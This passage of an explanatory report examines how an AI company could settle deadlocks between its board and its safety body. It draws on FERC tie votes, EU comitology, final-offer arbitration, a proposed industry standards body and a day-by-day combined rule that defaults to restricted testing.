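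Two Democratic commissioners supported the filing and two Republicans opposed it, according to E&E News' *Ohio utility regulators urge Supreme Court to rein in FERC*. On September 29, the commission gave notice that the rule had taken effect because its members were "divided two against two as to the lawfulness of the change" (FERC, 2024). PJM's own proposal was the default outcome, so the opponents needed a majority to stop it.

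Until 2018, the losing side could not go to court either. A federal appeals court had held in 2016 that a deadlock is not an order, which left judges with nothing to review. Congress then amended the act so that a tie that lets a rate change take effect counts as an order accepting the change, and each commissioner must put a written explanation on the record.

The Third Circuit's *PJM Power Providers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023) was the first ruling under that amendment. Associations of power producers argued that a deadlocked agency has no reasons, so a court must always find its action arbitrary. The judges replied that this would let any opponent cancel a rate change just by suing. They treated the two supporting commissioners' 86-page joint statement as the reasons for the approval, reviewed it as deferentially as they would a majority decision, and upheld the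 rule. In October 2024, the Supreme Court declined a request from Ohio's regulators to consider whether judges should defer to a tied commission (Farah, 2024, *Supreme Court denies case seeking to rein in FERC*).

### When governments abstain

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, has a similar power. Under *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011), a committee of representatives from the member states votes on many of the Commission's draft decisions. A qualified majority requires at least 55 percent of the states, representing at least 65 percent of the population. The Commission must adopt a draft that a qualified majority favors and normally may not adopt one that a qualified majority opposes. If there is no qualified majority either way, the committee gives "no opinion" and the Commission "may adopt" the draft.

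As an extra safeguard, the Commission cannot adopt a draft that concerns health after a single inconclusive vote. It can take the draft to an appeal committee, where the same governments vote again. If that vote is also inconclusive, the Commission may adopt the draft.

In practice this mostly adds delay. According to a summary reproduced by Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation, the appeal committee discussed 12 drafts on health and consumer policy in 2018 and gave no opinion on any of them. The European Commission adopted 11. The Commission wrote in 2017 that votes on authorizing genetically modified organisms had never produced a qualified majority for or against, and that the appeal committee had always repeated the result of the first vote. A company that responded to a deadlock by having its board and safety body meet again could expect much the same.

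The best-known case is glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. On October 13, 2023, the member states failed to reach a qualified majority for or against renewing its approval for ten years, and the appeal committee failed to reach one on November 16. Food Safety News' *EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock* (2023) reports that Germany, France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands abstained, and lists only Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg as opponents. The Commission then renewed the approval for ten years. In 2022, it had extended the previous approval by a year, also without a qualified majority, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will extend authorisation of glyphosate for one year*.

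### Who answers for the result

The European Commission (2023) said after the November vote that it was "now obliged to adopt a decision" before the approval ran out on December 15. But it was not obliged to approve the renewal, because the regulation only provides that the Commission "may" adopt its draft. In a 2017 proposal, reproduced by EU Monitor, the Commission had described this discretion as "significantly reduced" when it decides on authorizations. Unlike governments, it cannot abstain, but it could still have weighed the evidence differently and refused the renewal. The rules therefore don't fully explain its choice.

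Abstaining governments could therefore tell farmers they had not voted against glyphosate and tell environmentalists they had not voted for it. The Commission could defend itself by citing the rules and the assessments of the EU's food safety and chemicals agencies. The 2017 proposal would have made each government's vote in the appeal committee public and allowed a further referral to ministers, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Reform of the Comitology Regulation* (2021). It would also have changed the voting rules to make "no opinion" less likely.

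The FERC arrangement makes responsibility clearer because two named commissioners have to defend the approval and a court can review their reasons. A company could copy this by requiring each member of an evenly split safety body to write a short explanation. Members should write these before the deadline, while the others can still respond, unlike the FERC commissioners, who wrote theirs after the rule had taken effect.

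The main weakness of approval by inaction is that the applicant gains when the other side is slow, and written reasons do not fix this. A board could send a part-time safety body thousands of pages of test results near the end of the period and wait. The body would then have to refuse just to get time to read them.

### Letting an outsider choose

A company can also end a deadlock by asking an arbitrator to decide. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can impose any terms. If both sides expect the arbitrator to split the difference, they may be less willing to compromise. Labor scholars call this reluctance the chilling effect. On the report's scale of strictness, offers of 3 from the board and 8 from the safety body would produce a rule of 5.5. If the board offered 0 instead, the rule would be 4, and the safety body could respond by asking for 10.

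In 1966 the economist Carl Stevens proposed a remedy now known as final-offer arbitration. Each side submits a text, and the arbitrator must choose one of them unchanged. Suppose the possible rules lie on a numbered scale, and the arbitrator, who thinks 6 is right, picks the closer offer. If the board offers 3 and the safety body offers 8, the arbitrator picks 8, which is only 2 points away. The board could win by moving to 5, but the safety body could then win by coming down to 6.5, and the two keep moving until they meet at 6.

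The two texts meet only if both sides know the arbitrator's view. Suppose both sides think any view from 4 to 8 is equally likely, and each cares about the average result. The board's best offer is then 4 and the safety body's is 8, and each has an even chance of winning. If the board offered 5 instead, it would win five times in eight, but the average rule would rise from 6 to 6.125, which is worse for the board. An unpredictable arbitrator can therefore leave the two texts far apart, so the company should publish the standard that the arbitrator will apply.

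Final-offer arbitration also discourages the exaggerated proposals that a stricter-of-two default can reward, since an extreme text is likely to lose. If a policy has several parts, the arbitrator could choose one side's whole text or choose between the two sides' versions of each part. Arbitrators of public employees' contracts in Wisconsin had to choose one side's whole package, while Iowa's chose item by item. Choosing a whole text avoids combinations that nobody designed or can afford, but the better text may contain a bad clause.

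### Does arbitration discourage settlement?

Major League Baseball has used final-offer arbitration for players' salaries since 1974, and most eligible players settle before a hearing. Many clubs refuse to negotiate a one-year salary after the two sides exchange figures, so the pressure to settle comes before the exchange rather than just before the hearing. But a salary is a single number, and both sides can look up what similar players earn. A board and a safety body would have no comparable cases to consult for a new model.

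Laboratory evidence is less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie, Farber and Spiegel, 1992), pairs of people bargained under different rules. Disputes were least common without arbitration, when failing to agree cost the bargainers most. Final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration. The results suggest that people settle mainly to avoid the cost of a dispute, and that any arbitrator who lowers this cost will get more cases.

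More disputes can be acceptable if the alternative is months of deadlock, but a company should not judge the arbitrator by who wins. In *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, Ashenfelter and Bloom (1984) found that unions won well over half of the final-offer cases in New Jersey police pay disputes. The unions seem to have made more cautious offers, which win more often but gain less, and Ashenfelter and Bloom did not attribute the result to bias. A safety body that won most of its cases might likewise have asked for too little.

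### Who could decide for an AI company

An arbitrator for an AI company would need technical knowledge, access to secret test results and no stake in the outcome. An industry standards body could provide one. On September 15, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create such a body, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wanted an organization to test the most powerful systems before release. It is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

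Most other details come from unnamed people. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the planned name. No established news outlet appears to have reported a launch.

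*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the plan's functions. The body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, clarify how companies should carry out their voluntary safety commitments, and accredit auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it would run tests itself. None of these functions includes settling a dispute inside a company. FINRA runs an arbitration service for investors and brokers, so the founders could add one, but a federal agency supervises FINRA.

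Independence would be the harder problem. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported that Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry. A rival with influence over the body could profit from delaying OpenAI's model, or could treat it leniently in the hope of getting the same treatment. The choice of experts could also create conflicts of interest. Paul Christiano, one of the reported candidates for scientific adviser, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and would presumably have to stand aside from any OpenAI case.

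Smaller companies and competition authorities also object on antitrust grounds. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from antitrust law, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). An arbitrator who decides one company's internal dispute raises less of a problem than rivals who agree on a common pace, unless those rivals appoint the arbitrator.

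A government regulator would be more independent of the industry. In November 2026, Australia announced plans for one that would enforce mandatory protections on developers of the most advanced AI, including independent evaluation of their models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government had not published draft legislation or a start date. Such a regulator could decide that a company's release would break the law, but it might have no power to choose between two lawful versions of a policy, which is what the board and the safety body would need.

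The company could instead appoint a standing panel before any dispute arises. The board and the safety body would each name one member, and those two would choose a third. If they could not agree within a week, an outside institution would choose the third member. If the seats were still empty when a dispute began, a body that preferred a deadlock could reject every candidate, as Anthropic's trust could do with outside reviewers. Accredited auditors from a standards body could serve if they had no ties to competitors. The company would probably have to write the panel's power into its charter, since directors keep their legal duties no matter who chooses the policy text.

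### A combined rule, day by day

A single rule can combine these devices. A change that tightens the policy would apply provisionally, a change that loosens it would fail unless both bodies consented, a model that the policy does not cover would stay in restricted testing, and the panel would issue its decision on a fixed date.

Suppose the company has two disputes at once. One is over the new model in the running example. In the other, the safety body wants to cut the period for reviewing a customer's suspicious request from a day to an hour because of drift.

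| Day | The new model | The review period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either body files a notice that the policy does not cover the model, which moves into restricted testing | The safety body adopts the one-hour limit, which applies at once |
| 14 | Each body files a full text with a cost estimate | The board accepts the limit or files an alternative |
| 40 | Outside testers report to both bodies and the panel | Staff report how the limit has worked |
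| 50 | Both bodies submit sealed final texts | Both bodies submit sealed final texts |
| 60 | The panel chooses one text | The panel chooses one text, and the provisional limit ends |

During restricted testing, a listed group of staff and outside testers can use the model in an isolated environment, including for finding and fixing security flaws. Nobody can sell it or give it general access to company systems. The testers therefore keep working even if the board and the safety body have rejected each other's drafts.

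The provisional limit resembles an emergency power in the EU regulation. In urgent cases, where the underlying law allows it, the Commission can adopt a measure that applies immediately for up to six months. It must submit the measure to the member states' committee within 14 days and, under the usual procedure, repeal it if a qualified majority opposes it. The board has less power under the combined rule than that committee does, because it cannot end the limit by itself, but the limit expires after 60 days unless the panel supports it.

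A proposal to loosen a rule would not go to the panel. If the board wanted to extend the review period from one day to two and the safety body refused or never answered, the one-day rule would stand. If such proposals did go to the panel, the board could reopen any rule it had once accepted and hope the panel took its side. The drawback is that a rule that has become too strict as circumstances changed can stay in place for as long as the safety body favors it.

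The date affects the bargaining long before the panel meets. Restricted testing is at about 8 on the scale, the safety body's ideal, so without a date the safety body could wait indefinitely. If both bodies expect the panel to choose 6, the safety body should accept any rule of 6 or stricter on day 0. Suppose the board dislikes two months without sales as much as a rule 1 point stricter. It would then accept a rule as strict as 7 to avoid the wait. Both bodies can therefore gain by settling early between 6 and 7.

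### How each side could abuse it

The dates under this rule run from the first notice, so nobody has to declare a deadlock, but someone must still decide whether the notice is valid. A safety body could hold up every release for 60 days by claiming that each new model falls outside the policy. The panel should therefore rule on a disputed notice within a week. Managers could have an incentive to avoid a notice by calling a new model an ordinary update, so the dates should also run from a listed test result, even if neither body files anything.

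Extensions are a more serious weakness, as FERC's history shows. Opponents of a FERC order must ask the commission to reconsider before they can go to court. If it does not act within 30 days, the law treats the request as denied and they can sue. FERC got around this by issuing "tolling orders", which gave it more time without addressing the request. Davis Wright Tremaine's *D.C. Circuit Ends FERC Practice of Delaying Judicial Review Through Tolling Orders* (2020) describes FERC as routinely issuing these orders in every case, sometimes causing delays of years.

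The delay favored whoever could act in the meantime. In the case that ended the practice, a company began court proceedings to take land for a gas pipeline two weeks after FERC approved the project, while the landowners were still waiting for their chance to challenge the approval. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that FERC could not use a tolling order to stop the 30-day clock. FERC has since issued notices that a request stands denied, sometimes adding that it intends to address the arguments in a later order (S&P Global, 2020).

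The combined rule should likewise treat a request for more time as no answer. The two bodies could agree in writing to one extension, but neither they nor the panel could impose one. If managers kept outside testers away from the model, the decision would be due one day later for each day of access lost. This delay would hurt the board's side, because the company could not sell the model in the meantime. The date would not change if the safety body's own experts were slow.

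If one body files no text by day 50, the panel should choose between the other body's text and continued restricted testing. Otherwise, a board could win by filing an extreme proposal while the safety body is short-staffed, much as a utility's filing takes effect when FERC is deadlocked.

A safety body might also try to renew a provisional limit repeatedly. After losing on day 60, it could adopt a limit of 61 minutes the next day. The EU regulation caps an urgent measure at six months but does not expressly forbid another one afterwards. A company could prevent this by barring a new provisional limit on the same subject for six months, unless there has been an incident or a new test result since the panel's decision. The panel, not the safety body, would judge whether the evidence was new.

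The panel's decision on the new model should stay in force until both bodies agree to replace it, though either could reopen it after a year. In bargaining theory, automatic end dates can make concessions easier, but here an expiry would send a model that customers already use back into restricted testing. The safety body could then cut off the company's revenue by refusing to renew the decision.

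The panel can also be wrong, since it can't measure the small chances of disaster in the cost test for a pause any better than the two bodies can. The company could keep irreversible steps outside the panel's power, so that publishing a model's weights always needed the consent of both bodies. If the panel misses its deadline, a substitute named in advance should choose between the same two texts within 14 days. Restricted testing would continue until the panel or the substitute decided, so even this rule defaults to a pause if neither does.
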